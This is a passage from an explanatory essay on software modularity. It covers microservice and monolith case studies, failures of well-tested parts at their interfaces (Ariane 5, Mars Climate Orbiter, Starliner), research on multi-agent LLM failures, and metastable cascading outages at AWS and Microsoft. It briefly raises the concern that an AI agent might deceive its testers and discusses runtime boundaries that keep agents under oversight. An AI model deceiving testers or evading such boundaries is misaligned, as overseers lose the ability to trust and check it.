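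Amazon also reorganized its developers into small teams, each responsible for a particular product or feature. Previously, all the teams had to coordinate on every release. Vogels reports in *Modern applications at AWS* (2019) that Amazon went from dozens of feature deployments a year to millions. But the company also grew enormously and automated its testing and releases, so the split wasn't the only cause of the increase. Amazon also sells cloud computing to companies that follow its example, which gives it a reason to present the change favorably.

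Netflix began moving away from its monolith after a database failure in August 2008 stopped it from shipping DVDs for three days. By January 2016, it had replaced the monolith with hundreds of microservices and reported that its service was available more of the time. It had also moved from its own data centers to Amazon's over the same seven years, so it is difficult to say how much of the improvement came from microservices.

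### Why others merged theirs

Segment collects data about what people do on websites and apps and forwards it to more than a hundred other companies' products, such as Google Analytics. It started with a monolith in 2013, according to InfoQ (2020). When one product stopped responding, the messages waiting for it delayed deliveries to all the others, so Segment created a separate service and queue for each product.

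That fixed the delays. But the services shared some code, and engineers in a hurry would update it in one service and not the others. Eventually every service used a different version. Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018), Segment's own account, says three engineers spent most of their time just keeping the system running. Segment then merged more than 140 services into one. Its engineers had made 32 improvements to the shared code under the old arrangement, and a year later they had made 46.

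Segment changed its original design when it went back to a single service. It built a new system to replace the separate queues that had kept one slow destination from blocking the rest. It also cut the time to run all the tests from as much as an hour to milliseconds by replaying recorded responses instead of contacting each destination, though it might have been able to do that without merging anything. The merger also meant that a bug in the code for one destination could now crash the service for all of them.

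In March 2023, engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, reported that switching one tool to a monolith had cut its infrastructure costs by more than 90 percent. The tool checks streams for faults such as frozen pictures. Virtualization Review's *Prime Video Sparks Serverless Debate by Switching to Monolith* (2023) gave the mistaken impression that the whole video service had switched.

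The tool's first version split video into frames and stored them online for separate fault detectors to download. A coordinating service charged for every step, and each second of video took several steps. An engineer quoted in The Stack's *Amazon Prime Video team throws AWS Serverless under a bus* said that this version reached a hard limit at about 5 percent of the expected load. The new version kept the same components but ran them in one process, so the frames never left its memory. When one machine could no longer run all the detectors, the team ran several copies of the program, each with a different set of detectors. Each copy converts the video itself, because repeating this expensive step turned out to cost less than doing it once and sending the result to every copy.

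Vogels pointed out in *Monoliths are not dinosaurs* (2023) that Prime Video still used a distributed design for live football. He thought merging services was worth considering if they always handle the same requests, have the same scaling and security needs, and belong to one team. Adrian Cockcroft, a former cloud architect at Netflix, considered the merged service a larger microservice, not a monolith. Some of the apparent swing back to monoliths is therefore a difference in terminology.

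Uber has kept its microservices but grouped them. In 2012 and 2013 it had two main monoliths, and an error in either could bring down its whole service. By 2020 it had about 2,200 critical microservices, and Gluck reports that finding the cause of a problem could mean working through around 50 of them, owned by 12 teams. Uber sorted the services into 70 "domains" and began giving each domain a single official entry point. Roughly half the domains had one by 2020.

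A team that uses the map search domain no longer needs to know which services are inside it. This applies Parnas's criterion to groups of services, and it matters a lot at Uber because half of all microservices there disappear or are replaced every 18 months. But grouping services doesn't necessarily reduce their number. An Uber engineer quoted in High Scalability's *One Team at Uber is Moving from Microservices to Macroservices* said the total was still growing, although it had leveled off or fallen slightly in some parts of the company.

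### Which direction is more common?

Nobody seems to have a good count of how many companies are splitting programs and how many are merging them, but microservices are still common. DataCenterNews reports that 46 percent of backend developers, who write the parts of software that users don't see, use them. The figure comes from the survey of more than 12,000 people behind the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *State of Cloud Native Development Q3 2025* (2025). The foundation promotes this kind of software, and the figure doesn't measure how finely those developers divide their programs.

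Researchers have mostly studied splitting monoliths into microservices. *A Systematic Literature Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Migrating Monolithic Systems to Microservices* (2025) builds on several earlier reviews of such migrations. This focus may reflect what companies want help with, but it can't show how many of them later go back to a monolith.

Some companies seem to find the overhead annoying. In another survey, CNCF (2025) found that the share of organizations using service meshes, which manage the traffic between services, fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 42 percent in 2024 because of concerns about the work of running them. But an organization can drop its service mesh and keep all its microservices.

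The published cases are a biased sample, because engineers like to write about changes that worked. Segment's engineers did so both when they merged their services and earlier, in *Why Microservices Work For Us*, which said the company had "doubled down" on microservices. The cases can still help explain why a design helped or hurt, but counting them would not show which design usually works better.

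### What carries over to AI

Amazon and Uber split their software when many engineers were getting in each other's way. Segment merged its services when a small team had too many to maintain. Gluck advises small companies to consider doing without microservices for some time. The best number of pieces therefore depends on the amount of work, the number of teams and the quality of their tools, so software practice doesn't support ever finer division as a general rule.

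AI changes all three, but it's not obvious in which direction. Coding agents could have updated Segment's shared code in all 140 services overnight, which would have removed much of the reason to merge them. But agents could also make a monolith easier to work on by resolving conflicts between teams' changes.

The network matters much less when the services are language models. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a network delay of five milliseconds adds only 0.25 percent to the wait. The main drawback of a handoff between AI agents is that the next agent has to reread the context or do without it. The closest parallel is Prime Video's decision to convert the same video several times. Likewise, it may be better for two agents to each read the whole contract than for one to summarize it for the other.

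Parnas's distinction between the code people read and the program that runs also matters for Drexler's safety argument. Developers can test a module by itself even if it later runs inside a monolith. But a boundary meant to keep one part from seeing or doing something has to exist while the system runs. A reviewer that should not see a writer's reasoning has to run as a separate agent, and a separate payment service can hold a password that no other agent has. Like human checks between services, these boundaries add overhead that developers will be tempted to avoid.

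### Anthropic and Cognition on teams of agents

In June 2025, two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice in the same week. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave the hypothetical example of a team of agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent draws a background that looks like Super Mario, and another makes a bird that doesn't match. Cognition explained that every action involves decisions that nobody writes down, so agents need to see the full record of each other's work. The simplest way to arrange that is to use one agent.

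Parnas would probably have said that a module should hide decisions the other modules don't depend on, and that they did depend on the style of the artwork. The agents therefore needed to agree on the style before they started. Agreeing first works if someone can list such decisions in advance, which is much easier for a payment service than for a new game.

Anthropic's post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends others to search the web in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, the team did 90.2 percent better than a single agent. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate web-browsing benchmark, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from reading more. Anthropic also said that most coding tasks suit teams less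 well than research does, so the two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Agents working separately on the same program interfere with each other's work, a problem that doesn't arise when they only read.

Both companies have since qualified their positions. In early 2026, Anthropic advised developers to start with one agent and add others only for a specific reason, such as keeping irrelevant material out of an agent's context. Cognition, by contrast, now lets one Devin delegate parts of a large job to other Devins, and recommends having several agents contribute ideas or reviews while only one does the writing.

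Tools can determine whether dividing work among agents helps, as an Anthropic experiment from February 2026 shows. Sixteen copies of Claude, with no orchestrator, wrote a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. They worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. But when they tried to compile the Linux operating system, one enormous task, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. The researcher solved this by using an existing compiler for most of Linux and the new one for a random selection of files. Different agents then found different bugs, so they could work usefully in parallel again.

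## Why do projects fail where well-made parts meet?

The mismatched bird and background in Cognition's example could each have been good artwork. Engineers have the same problem with rockets and websites. Each part can meet its specification (the list of what it must do) while the specifications omit or contradict something that matters only when the parts work together.

Suppose the insurer's first AI service has to report the total on a repair bill, and its last service has to add sales tax to the amount it receives and pay the result. The total on the bill already includes tax, so the insurer pays the tax twice, even though both services pass every test their developers wrote.

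The opportunities for such mistakes grow faster than the number of parts. The number of possible pairs among n parts is

n(n − 1)/2

which is 45 for 10 parts and 1,225 for 50. If each pair had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a hidden conflict, a system of 10 parts would have about a 4 percent chance of containing one, and a system of 50 parts about a 71 percent chance. Real designs limit the pairs by letting each part deal with only a few others. If each of the 50 parts connects to four others, there are 100 connections, and the chance of a conflict falls to about 10 percent. This assumes that parts affect each other only through the connections on the diagram, which isn't always true.

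### A rocket unit that met its specification

Europe's Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a unit that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's design, including its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late pause. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it because they saw no reason to change software that worked. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast.

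The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and protected four, since protecting all seven would have added to the computer's workload. They thought the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The project's partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against that path.

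The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, and the board wrote that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it". Shutting down made sense for a random hardware fault, because a backup could take over. But the backup ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred.

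The project team had planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped them in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified by their own tests.

### A file in the wrong units

In 1999, NASA lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter, as the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* reported. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to take momentum out of its flywheels, and each firing changed its course slightly. Navigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked out the trajectory using data on the firings from Lockheed Martin, which built the spacecraft. The written interface specification required values in newton-seconds, but the file gave them in pound-seconds, so the navigators underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45.

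NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how the error went uncorrected for months. For the first four months, format errors made the file unusable, so the navigators made their own estimates from emails. The wrong units remained after the format was fixed, because a number in pound-seconds looks just like one in newton-seconds. The navigators saw within a week that something was wrong, but most of the thrust was at right angles to their line of sight, where they couldn't measure it directly. They also didn't know until long after launch that the spacecraft was sending its own, correct calculations to Earth.

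The spacecraft's asymmetrical solar panel made things worse. Pressure from sunlight on it built up momentum in the flywheels, so the thrusters had to fire 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to cancel the effect by flipping the spacecraft every day, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. A diagram of data exchanges would probably not have connected the solar panel to the navigation software.

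The navigators planned for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometers above Mars. They later calculated that it had come within 57 kilometers, and it couldn't have survived below 80. Unlike the Ariane unit, the thruster software didn't meet its specification. The written agreement was right, but nobody had properly checked the file against it.

### A flight tested in pieces

Boeing's Starliner capsule was supposed to reach the International Space Station on a flight without a crew in December 2019. According to NASA, the capsule copied the time from its rocket before the rocket had set the correct time for the launch. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* reports that this left the capsule's timer 11 hours ahead. Because of the error, the capsule missed the engine burn it needed to reach the station.

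Boeing had tested the software extensively, but engineers had split the simulation into chunks to avoid a run of more than 25 hours, according to GeekWire. SpaceNews reports that the launch test ended as soon as the capsule separated from the rocket, before a wrong time on its clock would have mattered. The test of the next phase presumably started with a correct clock.

The missed burn led engineers to check the rest of the software while the capsule was in orbit. They found a second error that could have made the service module hit the crew module after the two separated, and they sent up a correction about three hours before landing.

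### A website without an integrator

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, had outages and malfunctions when it opened on October 1, 2013. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency responsible, had awarded 60 contracts to 33 companies, according to HHS OIG's *Federal Marketplace Inadequacies in Contract Planning and Procurement*. One company built the core system and the parts that consumers used. Another built both the hub that checked applicants' income and citizenship and the system that verified their identities.

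The health department's inspector general, HHS OIG (2017), considered the lack of clear leadership the most critical mistake. No single official below the head of CMS was responsible for the whole project. When investigators asked who had led it, staff named four different divisions, and several named positions that had been vacant. The main contractor's statement of work was so broad that the company and CMS misunderstood the company's role.

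HealthCare.gov is a less clear case of good parts failing together, because the work was also badly behind schedule and CMS kept changing the requirements. An integrator with real authority might have noticed sooner that the site wasn't ready, but couldn't have finished the missing work.

### Is safety a property of the parts?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system. Engineers can test a valve's reliability on its own, but they can't judge a chemical plant's safety from one valve, because safety depends on what the rest of the plant does when the valve opens or closes. Reliability and safety can even conflict. Ariane's units shut down exactly as the specification required, but the rocket would have been safer if the units had kept sending their best estimates.

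One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost about ten weeks after the orbiter. Most likely, sensors in its legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, and the software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The software followed its requirements, which didn't mention the false signal, although sensors of this kind were known to produce one. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. She asks which actions would be dangerous if they came too early, too late or not at all, and whether the person or program in control has the information to avoid them. In the insurer's system, for instance, paying a claim is safe only after the policy check has finished.

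*The Ineliminable Anchor (2026)* applies the same reasoning to AI agents and concludes that checking each component can't replace checking the system.

Ariane's failure limits what Drexler can claim for testing components separately. He suggests reusing tested components in new products, which is roughly what Ariane's engineers did. A test shows how a service behaves under the conditions its testers thought of, and a new product may bring others.

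But separate testing still helps with Drexler's other concern, that an agent might deceive its testers. Component tests also catch ordinary errors with little effort. For example, a proper test of the orbiter's thruster file against its specification would have found the wrong units. Leveson's argument is a reason to test the whole system as well as the parts.

### Contracts, joint tests and someone in charge

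Engineers try to prevent such failures by writing better contracts between parts, stating what each part assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. The Ariane board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, which would have revealed the conflict with the new flight path. In *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA promised that equipment makers would explain how a unit behaves normally and when it fails, and that the rocket's designers would tell them how they planned to use it.

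Contracts cover only the assumptions that someone thought to write down, so engineers also test parts together. The best evidence for such tests comes from the Ariane accident. Investigators later ran the unit's software in a simulation with the real flight path, and it failed in the same way. The board concluded that a similar test before launch would have exposed the fault.

The evidence from Starliner is weaker. NASASpaceflight's *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) reports that investigators made 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation, including an end-to-end test before every flight. The Space Review quotes a description of the second uncrewed flight, in May 2022, as "exceptionally successful". But the crewed flight in 2024 had serious problems. Investigators attributed them to a combination of hardware failures, gaps in qualification,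 leadership mistakes and cultural breakdowns, according to a NASA statement published by NASA Watch (2026). Better software testing could have prevented only some of these problems.

Someone also has to be responsible for the whole project. After the orbiter was lost, NASA's board recommended appointing a systems engineer to connect the Polar Lander's spacecraft, instrument and ground teams. The lander was lost too, but it was due to arrive only about three weeks after the recommendation, so its loss is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

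HealthCare.gov is a more encouraging case. After the launch, CMS put its own staff and the contractors into joint teams, and within two months the site could handle heavy use. But CMS also brought in outside experts and concentrated on the most important functions, so it is hard to say how much the joint teams contributed. According to FedScoop, CMS later hired a systems integrator too.

Inquiries examine failures, so they can't show how often these methods succeed. The Ariane board noted that reviews in a program of that size deal with thousands of potential failures.

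Testing a whole system should be easier with AI services than with rockets. The insurer can run its chain of services on ten thousand old claims overnight and compare the results with what its staff paid, which would expose the double tax. Such testing is harder if an orchestrator chooses new services for every request, because some combinations would exist for only a few minutes and no one could test them all in advance.

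### How teams of AI agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,600 traces, or records of agents at work, from seven frameworks for building agent teams. They closely analyzed 150 traces to develop a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. Their human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A language model then labeled the full collection.

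| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | An agent doesn't know when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | An agent doesn't ask about an unclear request |
| Task verification | 23.5% | An agent checks the result incorrectly |

So most of the failures were not classed as misalignment between agents. Even that category includes cases where an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning, which can happen to an agent working alone. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* adds that developers can't tell from a system's architecture which of the 14 failures it is likely to have.

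The shares also depend on who labels the failures. In *Repair or Resample? (2026)*, three people independently sorted 536 failures using a different set of categories, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.574. They agreed more on where things went wrong, with all three picking the same step in 74 percent of cases.

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the original work exactly, but some have used its categories or examined similar questions with other agents. *Think Locally, Explain Globally (2026)* used the same 14 categories of failure and compared failed runs with successful ones. Agents using Gemini-3-Flash checked results incorrectly in 66 percent of failed runs and 14 percent of successful ones. They repeated steps in 71 percent of failed runs but also in 59 percent of successful ones, so a frequent fault isn't necessarily what makes a run fail.

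*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates between agents with 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35 percent of both groups. Agents failed to recover from an error in 94 percent of the failed debates and 37 percent of the successful ones, and failed to coordinate in 53 percent and 14 percent. The recovery result is partly circular, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has by definition not recovered from its mistake. The equal rates of reasoning errors are more informative and suggest that improving how agents handle mistakes might help more than improving their individual reasoning.

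Pitre and colleagues also compared systems that differed in only one respect. On questions that require several linked facts, letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Neither going from three agents to seven nor adding a hierarchy significantly reduced failures, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. The agents all debated the same question, so the results may not apply to teams that divide up a job.

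### Interfaces in ordinary language

AI agents often pass work to one another in ordinary language, whereas conventional software services mostly use typed interfaces, which specify the name and type of each item in a request. A payment service with a typed interface might require a number and a three-letter currency code. It would reject the message "about two hundred euros, less the excess", and the engineers would find out immediately that something was wrong.

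A language model could accept that message, or one with the details in another order, so a small change in one service is less likely to break the others. But the model can also misinterpret a request and return a plausible result. Here, the sender may give a figure from which the excess, the part of the loss that the customer pays, still has to be subtracted, while the payment service treats the figure as final. *MAESTRO (2026)* reports that faulty runs by teams of agents often finish without any clear error signal, and that AI judges may disagree about what went wrong.

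Agents could prevent many misunderstandings by asking questions, but they often don't. *The Collaboration Tax (2026)* classified the mistakes agents made when they failed to solve puzzles together. In 109 cases, most often in a cube puzzle, agents moved without confirming the layout. In another 78, they gave each other incomplete information. Such cases are hard to judge, and agreement among four experts on whether the agents had established a shared understanding had a kappa of only about 0.4.

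A typed interface can hide a misunderstanding too. Once engineers had fixed the format of the orbiter's thruster file, the navigation software accepted numbers in the wrong units. A sentence giving the same figure in pound-seconds would have included the unit, and a careful reader might have noticed it. Designers can get the same protection by making the unit a required field.

The insurer could combine the two, using typed fields for amounts, dates and tax, and ordinary language for explanations. It could also have the receiving agent restate an unusual request before acting, as pilots repeat instructions back to air traffic controllers. Restating requests uses extra computing and works only if the sender checks the reply.

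Using the same model on both sides may also help, because two copies are likely to interpret an ambiguous phrase the same way, though both can still misunderstand the customer. Pitre and colleagues found that single-model teams had fewer communication failures than mixed teams but more failures to recover from mistakes.

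## How can a fault in one service disable a whole system?

Services can disable each other even when they interpret each other's messages correctly. When one slows down or stops, the others send its work elsewhere or retry their requests, and these reactions can do more damage than the original fault.

Retrying failed calls can make a system much more reliable. Suppose a request needs 100 services, each available 99.9 percent of the time. If they fail independently, the request succeeds only about 90.5 percent of the time. If callers can try each service a second time, and the faults are brief and unrelated, the chance of failure at each service falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, and about 99.99 percent of requests succeed. Retries help much less when many requests fail at once for the same reason.

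### From one server to all of them

Suppose ten servers share 800 requests a second, so each gets 80, and each can handle 100. If one fails, the other nine get about 89 each. If a second fails, the remaining eight get 100 each, which is their limit. A third failure gives the remaining seven about 114 each, so they fail too. Automatically moving requests from failed servers to working ones protects customers from the first two failures, but after the third it overloads every remaining server and causes a cascade.

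In a retry storm, callers add load by repeating requests that have timed out. For example, ten servers might together be able to handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receive 800. If they stall and callers try every request four times, demand rises to 3,200 requests a second. Retries also multiply across layers. If a website tries an order service four times, the order service tries a stock service four times for each request it receives, and the stock service tries its database four times for each of those, one click can send the database 64 requests.

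When the stall ends, the servers can handle 1,000 requests a second again, and customers still want only 800. But with retries, 3,200 are arriving, and the servers spend much of their time on requests whose callers have stopped waiting. Those callers then try again. An overload like this, which sustains itself after its trigger has ended, is called a metastable failure.

If callers try every request four times, 250 new requests a second are enough to use the whole capacity. New demand has to fall below 250 before recovery is certain, although the same servers handled 800 easily before the stall. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give the general formula

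S = C / (a × b)

where S is the load below which the system always recovers, C is its normal capacity, a is the most that the feedback can multiply the load, and b is the most that it can divide the capacity. If the overload also halved the servers' capacity, for instance because they spent half their time clearing old data from memory, the safe load would be 125.

### What incident reports and models show

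The term "metastable failure" comes from *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), in which Bronson, Charapko and colleagues reviewed a decade of experience with very large systems. They found that these failures can happen without a hardware failure, configuration error or software bug, and that the root cause is often a feature meant to improve efficiency or reliability. Brooker (2021) welcomed the work but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

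Bronson and colleagues used simplified examples from Facebook and gave no figures on how common the failures are, so Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of public incident reports. In those reports and a case from inside Twitter, they found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. About 45 percent of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a bad configuration, and about 35 percent of incidents involved a spike in load. Outages most often lasted between four and ten hours.

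The sample is mostly outages severe enough for a public report, and the researchers often had to judge the cause from a brief description. The sample can't show how often retries cause trouble in general, because systems that recover by themselves seldom get a report. One exception was a database cluster running at 10 to 30 percent of its capacity, which recovered when the trigger ended.

Few companies want to pay for enough spare capacity to prevent every overload. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache, a store of recent answers, that handles 90 percent of requests, the system can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that load, the database gets ten times the requests it can handle. Its answers then arrive too late to refill the cache, so the overload continues.

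In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second on average and receives 9.5. Callers give up after nine seconds and retry up to three times. A spike raised arrivals to 20 a second for 200 seconds, and the queue was still full 600 seconds after the spike ended. With about 100 requests in the queue, a new request waits around ten seconds, slightly longer than the nine seconds after which its caller gives up and may retry.

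Reducing arrivals to 8 a second restored the server quickly, even though that is far above the safe load of 2.5 given by Huang and colleagues' formula. The formula assumes the worst possible feedback, so the service with a safe load of 250 might recover at a much higher load, depending on its queue and timeouts. Alvaro and colleagues' method can identify dangerous settings in milliseconds, whereas a load test can take a day or more, but they still use simulations to check the method's predictions.

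*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces the fault to a combination of parts that are each stable alone. A caller recovers lost requests by retrying, and a server recovers from a backlog by working through its queue. Together, they can prevent each other from recovering. In a simulated retry storm, making callers wait longer after each failure removed the problem. Serving original requests before retries also removed it, without the extra delay. Limiting the number of retries doesn't remove the problem, but it does raise the safe load, according to Huang and colleagues' formula.

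Farahbakhsh and colleagues also describe a gaming company where the same kind of loop made the number of active servers swing up and down, without the usual signs of overload. Testing each service separately would miss such a loop, and an alarm triggered only by slow responses might miss it too.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure that outlasted its trigger. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and three independent copies of a program keep DynamoDB's entries current. On October 19, one copy was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB in northern Virginia without an address.

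Engineers restored the address after about two and a half hours, but EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, still couldn't start new ones. Its management software has to check in with every physical machine every few minutes, using DynamoDB, and many of those checks had lapsed. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. Almost two hours later, engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, which cleared the queues.

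The delays then disrupted a safety feature that automatically tests whether servers are healthy before AWS sends them traffic. New servers were failing these tests because their network settings hadn't arrived yet, and the system responded by removing working capacity. Engineers had to turn off this automatic response. The disruption lasted until the following afternoon, almost 12 hours after they had fixed the address. Virtual servers that were running before the outage kept working throughout.

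### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

The November 12, 2026 failure of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, involved both a cascade and heavy retries. A July update had introduced a bug into the gateway servers that handle the service's traffic. Under load, processor cores competed for access to the same data until the server stopped responding. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the problem was worse on machines with more cores, and that Microsoft had tested the update on weaker machines.

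Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the bug. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says its servers could normally have handled all three at once.

Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) used measurements from internet providers to trace how the failure spread. Traffic moved from failed servers to working ones, which then hit the same bug. Of the 32 locations that went offline, half had lost more than half their normal traffic within 14 minutes. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain such failures, but they didn't contain this one, and more than 80 percent of the servers eventually stopped responding.

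During the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026, phones and mail programs kept trying to connect, raising connection attempts to as much as 68 percent above normal while responses fell to about 73 percent below normal. Servers that came back failed again under the waiting traffic. Microsoft's usual tools couldn't quickly undo a change made months earlier, so engineers had to write a new update to remove it. The outage lasted almost 24 hours, according to the final report, which is summarized in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

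Infoblox calls this a metastable failure, but the evidence is less clear than in Amazon's case because the bug that triggered the outage was still present when the returning servers failed. The retries made recovery harder, but it's unclear from these figures whether they alone would have kept the system down.

### The limits of the usual defenses

A retry budget limits a caller's retries to a small share of its requests, such as 10 percent. In the example with 800 requests a second, demand would then peak at 880, and the service could recover soon after the stall ended. But budgets also multiply across layers, so three layers with a 10 percent budget each can raise demand on the bottom one to about 1,065, slightly more than it can handle.

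Callers can also wait for a random time before they retry. If thousands of them lose their connection at once and all wait exactly five seconds, they all retry at the same moment. Random delays spread these retries out, but they don't reduce the number of attempts unless the waits also get longer, and longer waits slow recovery from the brief faults that retries handle well.

With load shedding, an overloaded service refuses some requests immediately so that it can finish others. Operators used it in more than half of the failures that Huang and colleagues studied. Refusing a request takes work too. If a refusal takes a tenth as much work as an answer, a service with a capacity of 1,000 requests that receives 3,200 can answer about 755 and refuse the rest. At 10,000 requests, it would spend all its capacity on refusals. The service should also avoid answering requests whose callers have stopped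 waiting.

A circuit breaker stops a caller from contacting a service that keeps failing and lets an occasional test request through to check whether the service has recovered. This protects the service but can turn a partial failure into a complete one. If one of a database's ten sections fails, a breaker that measures only the overall error rate may cut off the nine that still work. If many breakers reconnect at once, the returning traffic may also overload the service again.

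Isolation keeps groups of servers separate so that a failure in one can't spread to the others. This conflicts with redistributing traffic, because a group that takes on a failed group's customers also takes on the load that may have caused the failure. Network Incidents, a website that explains outages, describes a case at GitHub in October 2026. A healthy region took over jobs from a failing one and then had problems too. Complete isolation would have protected the healthy region but left the other region's users waiting.

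Operators therefore have to limit their own safety features. After its outage, AWS decided to cap how much capacity a failed health test can remove and to base how much work it accepts on the length of the queue. It also planned to test its recovery procedures at scale, since operators get little practice restarting a system that runs well every day.

### What changes when the services are AI?

AI services run on ordinary computers and networks, so ordinary faults can stop them. *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Microsoft's outage also took down its Copilot AI tools. But the outage doesn't show how AI agents behave when a service they call is overloaded, because the retries that Infoblox measured came from mail programs and phones. The effects of slow calls and improvised retries are still conjecture based on how AI services work.

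A conventional service might answer in 50 milliseconds and a language model in 20 seconds. At 800 requests a second, the conventional service has about 40 requests in progress and the model has 16,000. If the model stalls, many more callers could be holding memory while they wait, which is how GitHub's job service ran out of memory. Abandoned requests would also waste more computation, because a model may have done most of the work by the time its caller gives up. But callers that expect slow answers wait longer before they retry, so a retry storm should build up more slowly and give operators more time to react.

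The cost of AI calls may also discourage retries. At three cents a call, trying every request four times would raise spending from $24 to $96 a second, an increase that someone would probably notice.

Agents can retry in ways that conventional defenses don't recognize. An agent that gets no answer from a translation service might rephrase its request, split the document into pages or ask a different agent, which then calls the same service. A retry budget that counts only identical requests would miss all of these. Varied behavior could also help, since agents that respond differently are less likely to retry at the same moment. An agent can also understand a message telling it to retry in ten minutes.

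The services model suggests a better defense, because a service in Drexler's sense has limited time and resources for each task. An orchestrator could limit a task to, say, 20 calls in total, shared by every agent that works on it. Retries could then not multiply to 64 across layers, however the agents phrased them. An open-ended agent with no fixed limit would lack this protection. But the limit applies to each task separately, so a million tasks that stay within it can still overload a service.

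### When copies make the same mistake

Copies of one model can also fail together by giving the same wrong answer. Hadfield and Koh discuss AI agents that buy things for people and sometimes misjudge what those people want. These mistakes don't distort market prices if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. For example, if a million agents each misjudge a product's value by about $10 in random directions, their average error is around one cent. If the agents are copies that all make the same $10 error, their average error is $10.

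Shared errors can also leave people without alternatives. Suppose ten insurers each wrongly refuse 5 percent of applicants. If their errors are independent, almost nobody gets ten wrong refusals. If all ten use the same model and it judges each applicant the same way every time, all ten wrongly refuse the same 5 percent, even though no insurer makes more mistakes than before.

In debates run by Pitre and colleagues, single-model teams had trouble recovering from mistakes. This gives some support to the worry about copies, but small groups answering test questions are weak evidence about a whole economy.

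The defenses against overload don't catch wrong answers, because a service can respond quickly and look healthy while giving them. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid information instead, and the site blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours.

Hadfield and Koh write that putting AI agents into complex production could make the whole economy fragile. Automated traders were involved in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell sharply within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators traced the crash partly to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts at a pace tied to recent trading volume. High-speed traders' programs bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the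 first program sell faster.

A five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in prices, much as a circuit breaker gives an overloaded service time to recover. Researchers still dispute how much the large sale contributed to the crash. Because the traders used many different programs, the crash is better evidence of feedback between automated systems than of errors shared by copies of one program. This suggests that using a variety of models wouldn't be enough to prevent such failures.

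### Would a single model be safer?

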